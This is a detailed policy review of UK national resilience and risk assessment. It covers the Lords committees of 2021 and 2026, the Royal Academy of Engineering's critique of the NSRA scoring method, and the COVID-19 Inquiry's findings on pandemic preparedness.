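No government has appointed a chief risk officer of the kind the committee wanted. In 2022 the Treasury was planning to appoint a head of the risk management profession to raise standards among officials, and the post of head of resilience followed under the framework. Neither post came with an independent office that could audit departments. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, had also asked for a chief risk officer. Hillier, who chaired that committee, wrote in *Restoring resilience* that Whitehall opposed the idea.

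In 2025 the Cabinet Office also changed the structures around these posts, merging its resilience directorate, which worked on long-term preparation, with the unit that runs COBR, the government's emergency committee. The Cabinet Office says the merger supports a shift to practical delivery. It may well help people who plan for emergencies learn from people who manage them. But immediate crises could also take up the time of staff who should be preparing for much rarer ones, which is the imbalance the 2021 committee had complained about.

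Some independent checking has begun under other names. The Cabinet Office has promised that panels of outside experts will examine plans for crises that would affect the whole of government, and it ran a pilot in December 2025. For the first time, it also set up a team to challenge its internal assessment of 23 emergency capabilities. These measures are closer to the committee's idea than anything in the 2022 reply. But the Cabinet Office will convene the panels and helps to run the system they will examine, and its progress report contains no commitment to publish their findings.

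Ministers agreed with "the principle of investing in resilience" and promised to explore the subject in the strategy, but they did not go on to set a spending target. The committee had left the figure to its proposed new office, which was not created, so there was nobody to calculate it. The progress report lists individual sums, such as up to £2.5 million for voluntary groups, but no overall target.

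### Local forums, the academy and Parliament

Local resilience forums have no legal powers or duties of their own. The 2021 committee wanted to put them on a statutory footing and hoped the government would do this through its five-yearly review of the rules under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, due in March 2022. Ministers agreed in principle and said the review would make recommendations. They also cited £7.5 million a year for three years to support the forums, or about £200,000 a year for each of the 38 in England.

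By 2026 the next review was under way, with a deadline of March 2027. Meanwhile the government was testing changes in Northumbria, Cumbria, Greater Manchester, Suffolk and London. It set aside a further £3.5 million for this work in 2026–27 and created five local Chief Resilience Officer posts, one of which was still vacant in July. These officers provide strategic leadership in their areas. They share a title with the national post that peers have proposed, but have no authority over ministries.

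Ministers have preferred guidance to law. When a peer asked in April 2026 about keeping local resilience effective while the government reorganised councils, the minister described training, guidance and sharing good practice (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Two months earlier, the minister's department had said it had no plans to give council leaders or mayors seats on local resilience forums (Parallel Parliament, *Local Resilience Forums*, 2026). The Cabinet Office nonetheless says it will formalise the role of mayors in the wider system. On 26 November 2026 it updated the page for its *National Resilience Standards for Local Resilience Forums (LRFs)* (2020), which the forums use to assess themselves.

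In July 2025 the government consulted on a stronger legal duty for emergency services and councils to maintain partnerships with voluntary groups. In December it said it would analyse the replies further and consider options that did not need legislation.

The government has made more progress on training. The UK Resilience Academy, which ministers first proposed in the 2022 reply, teaches courses for the public sector, business and voluntary groups and is revising the occupational standards for people who work in emergencies. A separate Cabinet Office programme in crisis management has trained ministers and more than 4,500 civil servants since 2023, including over 155 of the most senior civil servants. The committee had asked for training for ministers and officials, so this recommendation has probably come closer than any other in the table to completing all four steps. It was also among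 the least threatening, since no department had to give up any authority. The number of people trained does not measure how much better they would perform in an emergency.

Parliament has more to examine than it did in 2021, because the government now reports on its action plan every year and accepted a yearly debate on the NSRA. Ministers said only that they would welcome scrutiny from the proposed joint select committee, which did not commit them to anything because Parliament sets up its own committees. A joint committee on the National Security Strategy already existed and had published a critical report on infrastructure in October 2022, but its remit is much wider than preparedness. Westminster Brief's *Defence Readiness Bill* records a debate in July 2026 in which a peer was still calling for new committees in both houses and an independent body to mark "the Government's homework".

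### The Biological Security Strategy

Results matched recommendations most clearly in biological security. The 2021 committee asked for a new strategy to replace the neglected 2018 one, and a published plan for carrying it out. Ministers accepted and promised to publish the strategy in 2022. It came out in 2023 and aimed to make Britain resilient to a spectrum of biological risks by 2030.

The government reports annually on the strategy's 15 outcomes. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office said that work had advanced on all 15 and that it expected to meet every medium-term commitment by 2028. It also set out a national approach to biosurveillance, the monitoring of people, animals and the environment for signs of disease. The committee had also wanted better surveillance, but it recommended a global scheme.

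After the pandemic, Exercise Pegasus, the largest national exercise of a pandemic scenario in British history, brought together ministries, the devolved governments and local forums over three main days. Its early findings went into a Pandemic Preparedness Strategy in March 2026, and officials aimed to finish a report on the exercise that winter. The 2021 committee had asked for regular exercises involving senior figures, with the lessons published by the government. Pegasus fits that request, but it was only one exercise, and it covered a danger the country had recently faced. Comparable exercises on less familiar catastrophes would be stronger evidence that the government had changed its habits.

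It is uncertain how much of this was due to the committee. The government had promised a new strategy before the committee reported, and after COVID-19 any government would have wanted one. The committee's more distinctive contribution was to insist on a way of tracking progress, because the 2018 strategy had failed from a lack of implementation rather than a lack of ideas. The annual reports partly meet that need, but they are the government's account of its own work, and an outsider cannot easily tell from them whether laboratories are safer or whether an outbreak would be detected sooner.

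### The second Lords inquiry

On 27 January 2026 the House of Lords appointed another special committee, the National Resilience Committee, chaired by Jean Coussins. Hazards Forum (2026), a hazard-management association that submitted evidence, gives 30 November as the deadline for the committee's report. The committee's remit was "to consider national resilience, including the role of local resilience". This is broader than the 2020 remit, which covered "disruptive national hazards", and no longer mentions risk assessment. By mid-July the committee had held twenty evidence sessions. It also visited Finland and the National Situation Centre, and took part in a simulated emergency.

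The House of Lords National Resilience Committee published *Are we ready? Building a culture of resilience* (2026) on 16 November. Its main finding was that the country was underprepared for "potentially catastrophic risks" and that the government appeared complacent. It also found that plans mostly dealt with one emergency at a time, although several might happen together or trigger one another. Dozens of committees, strategies, action plans and frameworks had "resilience" in the title, but most were unconnected, and nobody could turn national plans into coordinated action.

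Much of the evidence was about supply chains. Britain imports 80% of the active ingredient for penicillin antibiotics from China, and its last antibiotic factory closed in 2025. Nine retailers sell about 94.5% of supermarket food. EconoTimes reports in *UK Lords Panel Urges Cross-Sector Tests for Emergency Plans* (2026) that this food passes through 131 distribution hubs and that witnesses said stocks of some commodities last only two or three days. The committee also cited the 2024 CrowdStrike failure, in which a faulty software update disrupted aviation, health care, banking and emergency services. The charge of complacency is less firmly established than these facts because it is a judgement about attitudes.

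The committee paid far more attention to hostile states than in 2021. It described a steady campaign of cyberattacks, violence by proxies and threats to undersea cables, and reported more than 90,000 attempted cyberattacks a year on the defence system. It quoted the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, as saying that AI was "supercharging" dangers ranging from cyberattacks to the development of biological weapons. None of the numbered conclusions in 2021 had mentioned AI.

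*Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (UK Parliament, 2026) lists the committee's nine key recommendations, starting with leadership. A cabinet minister would be responsible solely for resilience, supported by a Chief Resilience Officer at the rank of permanent secretary, the highest in the civil service. Angela Eagle, who gave evidence for the government in July, was a minister of state responsible for security as a whole. The committee also recommended that the Cabinet Office write a single national strategy within six months, with clear responsibilities, common standards and measurable objectives. Local resilience forums would gain statutory status and stable funding, and new regional centres would connect them to national decisions.

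The committee also wanted reserves of essential goods, more domestic production of medicines, regular stress tests across industries, and publication of Britain's performance against seven standards of civil preparedness that NATO members agreed in 2016. It asked ministers to abandon a plan to switch off television broadcasts received through an aerial, because these broadcasts would give people another source of information in an emergency. It also judged that the government's legislation was falling behind. Martin (2026) reported in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the committee called for a wider scope for cybersecurity regulation eight days before an important vote on a bill that had been in development for more than five years.

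The government normally has two months to answer a Lords committee, so a formal reply was not yet due in early December 2026. The updated standards for local forums came out ten days after the report, but the Cabinet Office had promised them in July, so they were not a response to the report.

### The two lists compared

| Subject | 2021 committee | 2026 committee | Change in the request |
|---|---|---|---|
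| Leadership | Government Chief Risk Officer heading an independent office | Cabinet minister solely for resilience, with a Chief Resilience Officer | Moved inside government |
| Ministerial coordination | Restore the National Security Council subcommittee | A National Security Council subcommittee on resilience | Repeated |
| Checks on departments | Published audits by the independent office | A Head of Preparedness in each department and regular tests of plans | Weaker on independence |
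| Strategy | Improve the strategy then in preparation, and renew the one on biological security | One national strategy within six months | Stronger |
| Money | A spending target | Multi-year funding | Less precise about the total |
| Local resilience forums | Statutory footing and ringfenced funds | Statutory footing, sustainable funding and regional centres | Repeated and extended |
| Infrastructure and business | A legal duty to publish audited continuity plans | A legal duty to carry out stress tests | Similar aim, different duty |
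| Parliament | Yearly debate and a joint select committee | Annual statement by the prime minister | More senior minister, no new committee |
| Training | Residential course for rising leaders | National course for senior leaders, modelled on Finland's | Repeated |
| The public | A booklet every two years | A booklet for every household and an emergency app | Repeated and extended |
| Essential supplies | Little | Reserves, domestic production and more varied suppliers | Largely new |

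The two committees disagreed most about who should be in charge. The 2021 committee rejected a minister for resilience, agreeing with Oliver Letwin that the post would never be senior enough. The 2026 committee tried to solve this by proposing that the minister sit in the cabinet. That would help, but Letwin's objection still partly applies, because a cabinet minister with a small department would have to compete with colleagues who run hospitals and schools.

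Neither the summary of the 2026 report nor its list of key recommendations includes an independent office. A Chief Resilience Officer would be a senior civil servant working for a minister, and could press departments hard in private but could not publish a report saying that the minister's own preparations were inadequate. So although the job titles sound alike, the 2026 committee asked for stronger management, while its predecessor had mainly asked for outside scrutiny.

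The second list also contained less about the most extreme risks. The 2021 committee had wanted officials to look fifteen years ahead at unlikely dangers and to keep a separate list of the very worst ones, and the key recommendations of 2026 contain nothing comparable. Stocks of medicine, household supplies and backup communications are valuable in many emergencies, and supply chains would matter in a catastrophe too. But the second committee's proposals are mostly suited to severe disruption of a society that is still working, although it wrote of catastrophe.

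### What the repetition shows

Some witnesses to the second inquiry thought that governments habitually praise reform and then avoid it. Boor, in *Written evidence (NLR0007)*, described a pattern going back to the 1990s of "words of acknowledgement followed by incremental adjustment". Boor was not a neutral witness, because ministers had not taken up his own proposal. But according to a transcript published by UK Parliament, Coussins told officials at one of the inquiry's hearings that several submissions had described the action plan as heavy on response and recovery and light on planning and preparedness. The 2021 committee had heard much the same about the NSRA.

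The case of the local forums supports this view best. Peers had to ask twice for a statutory footing, and not because of any new threat. The government agreed in principle in 2022, when a review of the relevant law was already in progress, and in 2026 it was gathering opinions for the next review. There may be good reasons not to legislate, such as the cost of new duties or the value of local flexibility. Ministers could have given those reasons and refused, as they did over payments to volunteers, but by agreeing in principle they avoided both making the change and arguing about it.

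Other recommendations were repeated partly because the government had made progress. The second committee could ask for the academy to take in more businesses and voluntary groups only because the academy now existed. The same is true of the household booklet. In 2022 ministers agreed in principle to do more to inform the public, and by November 2026 they had a website and a three-year campaign, Be Ready, which advised households to keep three days of supplies. The committee welcomed the campaign but still wanted a printed booklet in every home, as Sweden has. After almost five years, the government had done perhaps half of what peers asked for on this item.

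New circumstances explain more of the second list. Four of its nine key recommendations have clear predecessors in 2021: those on leadership, local forums, duties on business, and information for the public. The proposals on supply chains, cybersecurity, backup communications and NATO standards are mainly new. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began two months after the first committee reported, and the last antibiotic factory closed four years after that report. Even if the government had carried out every 2021 recommendation, it would still have faced most of these criticisms.

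The call for one strategy is harder to classify. In 2021 the Integrated Review promised a national resilience strategy. The government then published a framework in 2022, an action plan in 2025, and separate strategies for biological security, pandemics and other subjects, with more to come for energy and transport. Officials could fairly say that each one was progress, but the second committee complained that together they left responsibilities unclear. Another document will not help unless it replaces some of the existing ones.

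It is hard to tell from the government's reporting how much has changed. Much of the 2026 progress report is a list of publications, consultations, pilots and commitments. In the foreword, the security minister says the government has already published a transport resilience strategy, but the body of the report lists it as due for publication later in 2026. The Cabinet Office also credits the COVID-19 and Grenfell Tower inquiries for several changes but never mentions the 2021 Lords committee. This does not prove the committee had no effect, since Dowden had acknowledged it earlier, but by 2026 the statutory inquiries were the reviews officials felt they had to answer.

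The proposals that stalled were harder for ministers to adopt than those that went ahead. Ministers could set up a subcommittee, open an academy or publish a strategy by their own decision and at modest cost. Giving local forums a statutory footing requires legislation, a spending target would bind the Treasury, and an independent office would have the job of criticising the government that created it. New threats cannot explain why these three proposals made so little progress. The review of the Civil Contingencies Act, due in March 2027, will give ministers another opportunity to decide whether to put local forums on a statutory footing.

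## The engineers' review of Britain's risk assessment method

In January 2021, while the Lords committee was still hearing evidence, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method behind the 2019 NSRA. The secretariat wanted advice it could use in the next edition, and the academy made thirteen recommendations. The academy wrote in its public report on the review, *Building resilience*, that the government had carried out many of them.

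### A "semi-independent" review

Joan Cordiner, a professor of process engineering at the University of Sheffield, chaired a panel of twelve. Most members were academics, including Jim Hall, who gave the Lords committee its figures on infrastructure failures. Members from public bodies included the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser on nuclear matters and the head of civil contingencies at the Met Office, the national weather service.

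The Academy consulted more than 130 people in ministries, local resilience forums and other public bodies about how they used the NSRA. It compiled 17 case studies of how other organisations handle risk. The electricity system operator, for example, plans for four versions of the energy system up to 2050, which differ in how fast the country cuts carbon emissions and how much society changes. The Academy then tested its proposals in workshops, where participants responded to deliberately provocative statements or worked through the assessment using several scenarios for one risk.

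The engineers examined the assessment method, not the scores of individual risks. They took the NSRA's stated purposes from the classified document but illustrated its scoring with the 2020 public risk register. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the engineers thought any particular risk had the wrong score.

In its March 2022 reply to the Lords committee, the UK government called the review "semi-independent". It did not define the term, but the likely reasons for it are that the secretariat that ran the NSRA had commissioned the review and set its scope, some of the panel worked for the state, and the secretariat led the wider revision to which the engineers contributed. Even so, the Academy published its own conclusions, including a proposal to replace the main tool the government used to compare risks.

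The public report did not appear until 21 April 2023, when the University of Sheffield (2023) announced it. Ministers had described their planned changes more than a year earlier, so in the meantime outsiders could not compare them with the engineers' recommendations. Most of the report is general advice for organisations that manage risk, and the thirteen recommendations to the government fill one page near the end.

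### How the 2019 method worked

Officials first consulted experts on which dangers to include. A risk qualified if it could plausibly occur within two years and do significant harm to Britain or its interests abroad. More than 130 risks qualified. The responsible ministry wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk before it was scored. For accidents and natural hazards, ministries estimated likelihood from data, models and expert judgement. For malicious acts, analysts weighed an attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. According to the Academy, the likelihood score gave the chance of the scenario occurring within one year, and the two-year period applied only to deciding which risks to include. The Lords committee, however, described the likelihood estimates as covering two years. Officials scored impact from 0 to 5 on each of the seven dimensions and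 combined the results into a single number for the matrix.

The likelihood and impact scales both increase by multiples. On the public matrix, the likelihood bands began at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%, so each started at five times the one before, which is smaller than the tenfold steps the Lords committee described. The lowest impact level covered 1 to 8 deaths, and the next three covered 9 to 40, 41 to 200 and 201 to 1,000. The highest covered more than 1,000.

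That ceiling is a serious limitation for extreme risks. The Cabinet Office's 2023 pandemic scenario had a case fatality rate of 2.5%. If half of the UK's population of about 67 million fell ill, roughly 840,000 people would die. This scores 5, the same as a disaster that kills 1,001, but would score 9 if the scale continued in fivefold steps. The method therefore gives 3,000 deaths the same score as 3 million, even though it distinguishes 30 from 300. None of the thirteen recommendations was to raise the ceiling.

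### Why the time period matters

If a disaster has the same chance *p* of occurring each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A yearly chance of 1% becomes 2% over two years, 4.9% over five and 26% over thirty. A minister who expects to hold office for two years might reasonably regard the danger as remote, but an engineer could not when designing a power station to run for thirty years.

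The period matters most when some risks are growing. Suppose one hazard has a constant yearly chance of 0.15%, while another starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points each year. An official who looked only two years ahead would give both the same 0.3% chance of occurring. Over thirty years, the chance is about 4% for the first and about 37% for the second.

The Academy argued that short forecasting periods leave too little time to build lasting protection, while very long ones make it unclear who is responsible for acting. It did not recommend a particular period, but it wanted officials to review fast-changing risks more often than slow-changing ones. Flood risk changes slowly, so a review every two years may be more often than necessary. Cyber risk can change within months, as it did when employees began working from home during the pandemic.

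When the government began assessing the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years instead of one, it kept the same percentage bands. A hazard with a steady yearly chance of 1.5% therefore rose from a score of 3 to 4, because its chance over five years is 7.3%. Anyone comparing the 2020 matrix with later ones could mistake the higher score for an increase in risk.

### Uncertainty, scenarios and linked risks

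Each risk appeared on the matrix as a single point, although some estimates were much better than others. The Academy found that confidence was greatest for hazards with a long, reliable record, such as flooding, and much lower for malicious acts and events that had never happened. Even influenza pandemics have been too rare to provide much data. A long record can also be misleading if conditions have changed, as the climate has.

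The engineers also objected to relying on one scenario for each risk. Ministries assumed that preparing for the worst plausible version would equip them for milder ones, but different versions of an emergency can require different responses. A single scenario can also understate the total risk. If a system could fail in ten independent ways, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one failure is almost 10%, but a ministry that scored only one would record 1%. The Academy recommended using a range of scenarios for each risk to show where the country would need additional capabilities.

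The Academy proposed a cross-government study of linked risks, which would map how emergencies and the plans for them depend on one another. The map would cover cascades, such as a storm causing a flood that cuts off power and then telephones, and coincidences, such as a flood in a town that already has a disease outbreak. Officials could also use it to find out whether two ministries were relying on the same generators. The Academy admitted that these connections are very hard to quantify, and officials would have to present them simply enough for planners to use.

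Experts already reviewed the finished assessments, but the Academy wanted outsiders to take part throughout. Secrecy limited who could take part, and it sometimes separated the people who analysed threats from the local responders who would deal with the consequences. The Academy therefore asked the government to review how much of the NSRA needed to be classified.

### Replacing likelihood with preparedness

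The most radical recommendation was to pilot a matrix that plots impact against preparedness. Officials would explore several scenarios for a risk and identify the consequences it shares with other risks, such as mass casualties or loss of power. They would then assess how well the country could prevent, limit, respond to and recover from those consequences. The whole government would assess preparedness for the shared consequences, while the responsible ministry would assess anything specific to its own risk. A risk would move across the matrix as preparations improved, so officials could see whether their work was having an effect. The Academy tried the approach on flooding with participants from the environment ministry and the Environment Agency.

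This is attractive for extreme risks because officials can count trained staff and medical supplies more reliably than they can estimate the chance of a disaster that has never occurred. A minister also could no longer dismiss a danger because its likelihood score was low. But likelihood should still affect how a country spends its money. If Britain were equally unprepared for two equally deadly disasters, they would occupy the same place on the new matrix even if one were a hundred times more likely. The Academy acknowledged that likelihood remains useful for natural hazards and for risks where the country cannot expand its response quickly. It suggested that officials could add likelihood to the matrix or consider it separately, but had not investigated how.

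### What the government changed

| Subject | The Academy's proposal | Government action by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic risks | Assess them separately, but keep the link with sudden emergencies | Separate process, with a public analysis in July 2025 |
| Review cycle | Revise each risk according to need | Rolling updates |
| Scenarios | A range for each risk | Extra scenarios for some risks, with the method under review again |
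| Linked risks | A map covering the whole government | Exercises promised in 2022, and software for analysing links in testing by 2025 |
| Outside experts | Participation throughout | More panels, with independent chairs, to challenge ministries' assessments |
| Secrecy | Review the classification | More detail in public, but the NSRA remains classified |
| Preparedness | Pilot the new matrix | Work on a pilot began by July 2025 |

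Officials used to produce the whole NSRA every two years, but rolling updates now let them revise a risk whenever the evidence changes. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) was the first public edition to draw on this process. Each entry in the register has a confidence rating, and lines on the register's matrix show how uncertain the scores are.

Progress on scenarios has been slower. In March 2022 the secretariat agreed to include several scenarios where doing so would reduce uncertainty or reveal different needs. According to the Cabinet Office, officials were again reviewing the method in July 2026, partly to consider multiple scenarios, and would introduce changes from 2027, six years after the Academy began its review.

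The preparedness matrix has taken even longer. In 2022 ministers promised only to consider giving more attention to vulnerability. In July 2025 the UK government reported that it had begun developing a pilot with the Academy and was recruiting academics and industry experts to advise on it. A year later, the Cabinet Office did not mention the pilot in its account of its work on risk assessment.

### Four dangers in three registers

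The registers of 2023, 2025 and 2026 show how the revised method treats particular dangers.

| Danger | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | General scenario, catastrophic, 5–25% | Same scores | Same scores, with half the population ill |
| Engineered pathogens | No separate entry; biological attacks grouped with other unconventional weapons | Same grouping, with engineering biology also a chronic risk | Same grouping |
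| Cyber-attack | Attacks on essential sectors | Revised scenarios for health and transport | New scenarios for data centres, water and police |
| AI | A long-term danger outside the matrix | One of 26 chronic risks | A chronic risk that can worsen sudden ones |

After COVID-19, the Cabinet Office replaced its influenza scenario with one that could fit a wider range of diseases. By 2026 its planning covered all five routes of transmission. The engineers wanted this kind of change, but the pandemic alone is enough to explain it.

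Engineered pathogens are much harder to find in the register. Officials group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks by size and plot each group's average score to protect sensitive information. The largest attacks had a likelihood of 1–5% in 2023, according to the Global Government Forum's *UK government risk register sets out 89 serious threats to national security*, but readers can't tell how much of that was biological. The 2025 edition has a separate entry for an accidental release from a laboratory, with a likelihood below 0.2% and an impact of only 2, which means 9 to 40 on the scale for deaths. It has no specific entry for a deliberately caused pandemic, though the classified assessment may include one.

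Cyber-attack received the most new material in 2026. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* that officials gave an attack on data centres a 5–25% chance within two years and estimated that it could cause up to 200 deaths. They were far less certain about a widespread digital outage, a scenario that draws on the faulty software update of July 2024. They put its likelihood between 1% and more than 25%, and its impact between moderate and catastrophic. Such wide ranges are of limited help in setting priorities, but a single estimate would have hidden how uncertain they were.

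The 2025 register has no AI emergency among its acute scenarios, and the main additions in 2026 do not include one either. In 2023, officials warned that AI could spread harmful misinformation or make the economy less competitive, the BBC reported in *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK*. By 2025 they listed the effects of AI's use and capabilities as a chronic risk. In the guide to the 2026 register, the UK government gives cyber-attacks as an example of an acute risk that AI makes worse, because AI can automate attacks and make them easier to launch.

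The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, is meant to help ministries, businesses and others plan for such long-term dangers. Officials do not give these risks the usual scores for likelihood and impact, because a gradual process has no single event to score. This approach suits the slow spread of misinformation better than a sudden emergency caused by an AI system, since planners would have no worst-case scenario on the matrix to prepare for. The Royal Academy of Engineering welcomed the separation of chronic and acute risks but called the interaction between the two assessments crucial, according to Manufacturing Management's *Royal Academy of Engineering comments on government response to COVID inquiry report*.

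### How much influence the engineers had

The Academy and the Lords committee advised the government at about the same time, and both wanted several scenarios, more openness and more attention to preparedness. Officials considered the two sets of recommendations together, so the best evidence of each body's influence comes from the points on which they differed. The Lords committee wanted the NSRA to include fifteen-year assessments of chronic risks, while the Academy wanted a separate process, which the government created. However, officials chose the Lords committee's figure of five years as the forecasting period for most risks.

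The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* (2023) credits the engineers with helping to change both the NSRA and the public register. Sheffield is Cordiner's university and had an interest in claiming this, but ministers had also acknowledged the Academy's contribution in 2022.

On the whole, the technical review achieved more than the Lords committee's proposals for new institutions. The secretariat already planned to revise its method and had asked for the advice, and most of the changes needed neither legislation nor a large budget. The engineers had also tested their proposals on the people who would use them. But the government moved fastest on the recommendations that fitted its existing system and slowest on the one that would have replaced the matrix. In the update that announced work on the pilot, ministers also said a new statutory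 body to scrutinise preparedness was unnecessary.

The review of the method also left the division of power unchanged. Ministries still score their own risks, and the expert panels can challenge those scores but are not responsible for them. The Treasury does not have to pay for protection even if the scores become more accurate.

The NSRA also remains an assessment of national emergencies, in which officials mainly score the harm within Britain, even when a disaster begins abroad. In the 2025 register, a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve Britain or its allies has an impact score of 4, one level below a failure of the national electricity grid. That ranking may help British emergency planners, but it is a poor guide to which event would do more damage worldwide.

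## The UK COVID-19 Inquiry on national preparedness

In May 2021 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, announced a statutory inquiry into the pandemic. Heather Hallett, a retired judge, became its chair that December. She divided the work into modules and began with resilience and preparedness, so that governments could act before the next emergency. Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), published on 18 July 2024, made ten recommendations. In January 2025 ministers said they broadly agreed with these, but six months later they rejected the one Hallett considered most important, an independent statutory body for preparedness.

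### What the Inquiry's powers added

The chair of a statutory inquiry can require people to hand over documents and testify on oath, whereas the Lords committee had depended on what ministers agreed to show it. Hallett's team obtained documents under compulsion and passed more than 18,000 of them to the core participants, the groups with a formal legal role in the Inquiry, including bereaved families. It also collected more than 200 witness statements and called 68 witnesses in June and July 2023.

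The Inquiry could also publish much of what it found, including classified details of the kind the Lords committee had to leave out. Hallett published the death tolls that officials had assumed in the classified assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019, and quoted letters in which scientific advisers criticised the method.

The Inquiry's power to compel evidence was also useful when a document was missing. Between 2008 and 2019, the government's risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread in 2002 and 2003. The Inquiry asked for the plan several times but received only interim plans that public health agencies had written for their own use. Hallett was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

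The first module covered all four nations of the UK and, as Starmer (2024) told Parliament, the period from 2009 to early 2020. Hallett left vaccines, protective equipment, and test and trace to later modules. Most of her recommendations apply to any "whole-system civil emergency", meaning one that affects every part of government and society, such as a pandemic or a national power failure. Her evidence came mainly from one pandemic, so it is a weaker guide to how well the UK had prepared for other emergencies of this kind.

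### What went wrong before 2020

Hallett concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, officials told him that the chance of an influenza pandemic was 3% in any year and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. They based the 3% on the three influenza pandemics of the twentieth century, which killed about 228,000, 5,000 and 37,500 people in the UK. They had combined the frequency of all influenza pandemics with the death toll of an exceptionally severe one. A range of scenarios would have distinguished severe pandemics from milder ones.

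Officials' 2019 assessment allowed for 820,000 deaths from influenza but only 200 from another new disease. The health department had based the lower figure on SARS alone, which infected about 8,100 people worldwide. In 2013 its expert advisers had said that another such outbreak was likely, but that they could not say more about its likelihood or impact. Hallett thought the department had made a significant error, because its scenario implied that only influenza could cause a pandemic.

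Officials also gave little thought to stopping a disease from spreading. Their influenza scenario left out the effect of any countermeasures because they considered this too hard to predict. Hancock called it a failure of "doctrine" to assume that the government could not prevent mass illness. He had an interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited, but Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, also said the government had not thought enough about how to stop a pandemic, though he thought it was sensible to plan for failure as well.

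Nobody had studied the side effects of a lockdown because nobody had planned for one. In 2022 a board of officials called this a significant gap and noted that lockdown was partly responsible for a 25% fall in economic output between February and April 2020. Hallett also found that most plans did not define vulnerable groups, and that the rest considered only medical conditions.

Government advisers had raised some of these weaknesses before the pandemic. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in October 2013 that officials did not consistently use the risk assessment for prevention. He raised the point twice more in 2014 and told the Inquiry he had been "beginning to sound like a broken record". In July 2019 his successor, Patrick Vallance, told the head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, Katharine Hammond, that the assessment did not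 adequately capture how one risk can amplify another. She agreed to explore the problem, but the pandemic began before this was done. These letters are some of the Inquiry's best evidence because they were written without hindsight.

Hallett blamed ministers for failing to challenge their advisers. She also blamed the advisory system for giving experts too little freedom to dissent, which encouraged groupthink. But Walport and Vallance did dissent, and although officials partly agreed with them, the problem in these cases was that nobody had to act on the advice.

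The number of bodies involved made it harder to know who should act. The Inquiry's charts of them became known at the hearings as "spaghetti diagrams". In Northern Ireland, at least five groups dealt with health emergencies. The devolved governments also copied the UK's risk assessments with little change. In Scotland's, for example, the main change was replacing UK population figures with Scottish ones.

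These mistakes are easier to see after a pandemic than before one. Two of the Inquiry's experts, Jimmy Whitworth and Charlotte Hammer, wrote that nobody could reasonably expect a country to be fully prepared for an epidemic of this size from an unknown pathogen, and Hallett agreed. Hammond said her secretariat lacked the capacity to write many pandemic scenarios. But officials could have corrected the worst omission by adding one scenario, a new respiratory disease that spread as widely as influenza. Whitworth said a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020.

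The next pandemic could also be much worse. COVID-19 killed between 0.5% and 1% of people known to have it, while the early figures for two other coronavirus diseases were about 10% for SARS and 35% for MERS. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the Inquiry that COVID-19 was possibly "quite far from the top" of the scale of potential pandemics.

### How the lessons of Exercise Alice were lost

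Exercise Alice, a February 2016 rehearsal for a MERS outbreak in Britain, is an example of officials identifying a problem and then leaving it unsolved. The health department commissioned the exercise after the chief medical officer raised concerns about the country's readiness. According to the news site The Canary, the report on the exercise recommended twelve actions, including ensuring there was enough protective equipment and reviewing the evidence on quarantine and self-isolation to recommend a "viable" approach. Officials also warned that they needed a tool for contact tracing.

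Three years later, the government's assessment of emerging diseases still assumed that basic contact tracing would control an outbreak. It allowed for 200 deaths and 2,000 other casualties, the same figures as in 2014. Hallett found no UK-wide plan for MERS that covered quarantine, contact tracing or border controls. The closest document was an internal plan from 2014, two years before the exercise. She concluded that before the pandemic the government had given too little attention to building an expandable system for testing, tracing and isolation.

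The government had not published the report, so outsiders could not check whether the twelve actions had been carried out. Moosa Qureshi, an NHS doctor, obtained a redacted copy through a freedom of information request in October 2021, according to NHS Providers' *Covid-19 public inquiry module 1 week 2*. The Inquiry later published the report on its website with its other evidence.

Even if officials had completed every action, they would not have been ready for COVID-19. MERS has caused only about 2,500 known cases worldwide, so a tracing system designed for it would have been far too small. But officials would have had trained staff and a working method to expand, and in reviewing quarantine they would have considered some of the measures they had to improvise in 2020.

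### Ten recommendations and the government's reply

The UK government and the three devolved governments all replied by Hallett's six-month deadline. In its reply of 16 January 2025, the UK Government (2025) said it "broadly agrees" with the recommendations, but it rejected or weakened several of them.

| Recommendation | Reply in January 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One ministerial committee and one group of senior officials in each government | Already set up | Closed by the government in July 2025 |
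| 2. No lead departments for whole-system emergencies; the Cabinet Office to lead | Lead departments kept, with a larger role for the Cabinet Office | The Cabinet Office co-leads on these risks |
| 3. A new approach to risk assessment | Agreed in part | Method under review, with changes due from 2027 |
| 4. One UK-wide strategy, reassessed every three years | No single strategy | A Resilience Action Plan and separate plans for each catastrophic risk |
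| 5. Better data, and research projects ready to start in a pandemic | Agreed | A system for monitoring biological threats and a tool for estimating how many people are vulnerable |
| 6. A UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | Regular exercises, but no three-year rule | Exercise Pegasus in 2025 |
| 7. Published findings within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six | Up to twelve months for the findings of the largest exercises | Pegasus report due in winter 2026 |
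| 8. Reports to each legislature at least every three years | Existing annual statement kept | Closed by the government in July 2025 |
| 9. Outside "red teams" to challenge plans and advice | Agreed | A team to challenge the assessment of emergency capabilities |
| 10. An independent statutory body | Left open | Rejected in July 2025 in favour of expert panels |

The government closed two recommendations without fully meeting them. Hallett wanted the leader or deputy leader of each government to chair its ministerial committee, but the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a less senior minister, chaired the new National Security Council (Resilience). Peers nevertheless asked for a subcommittee of this kind again in 2026.

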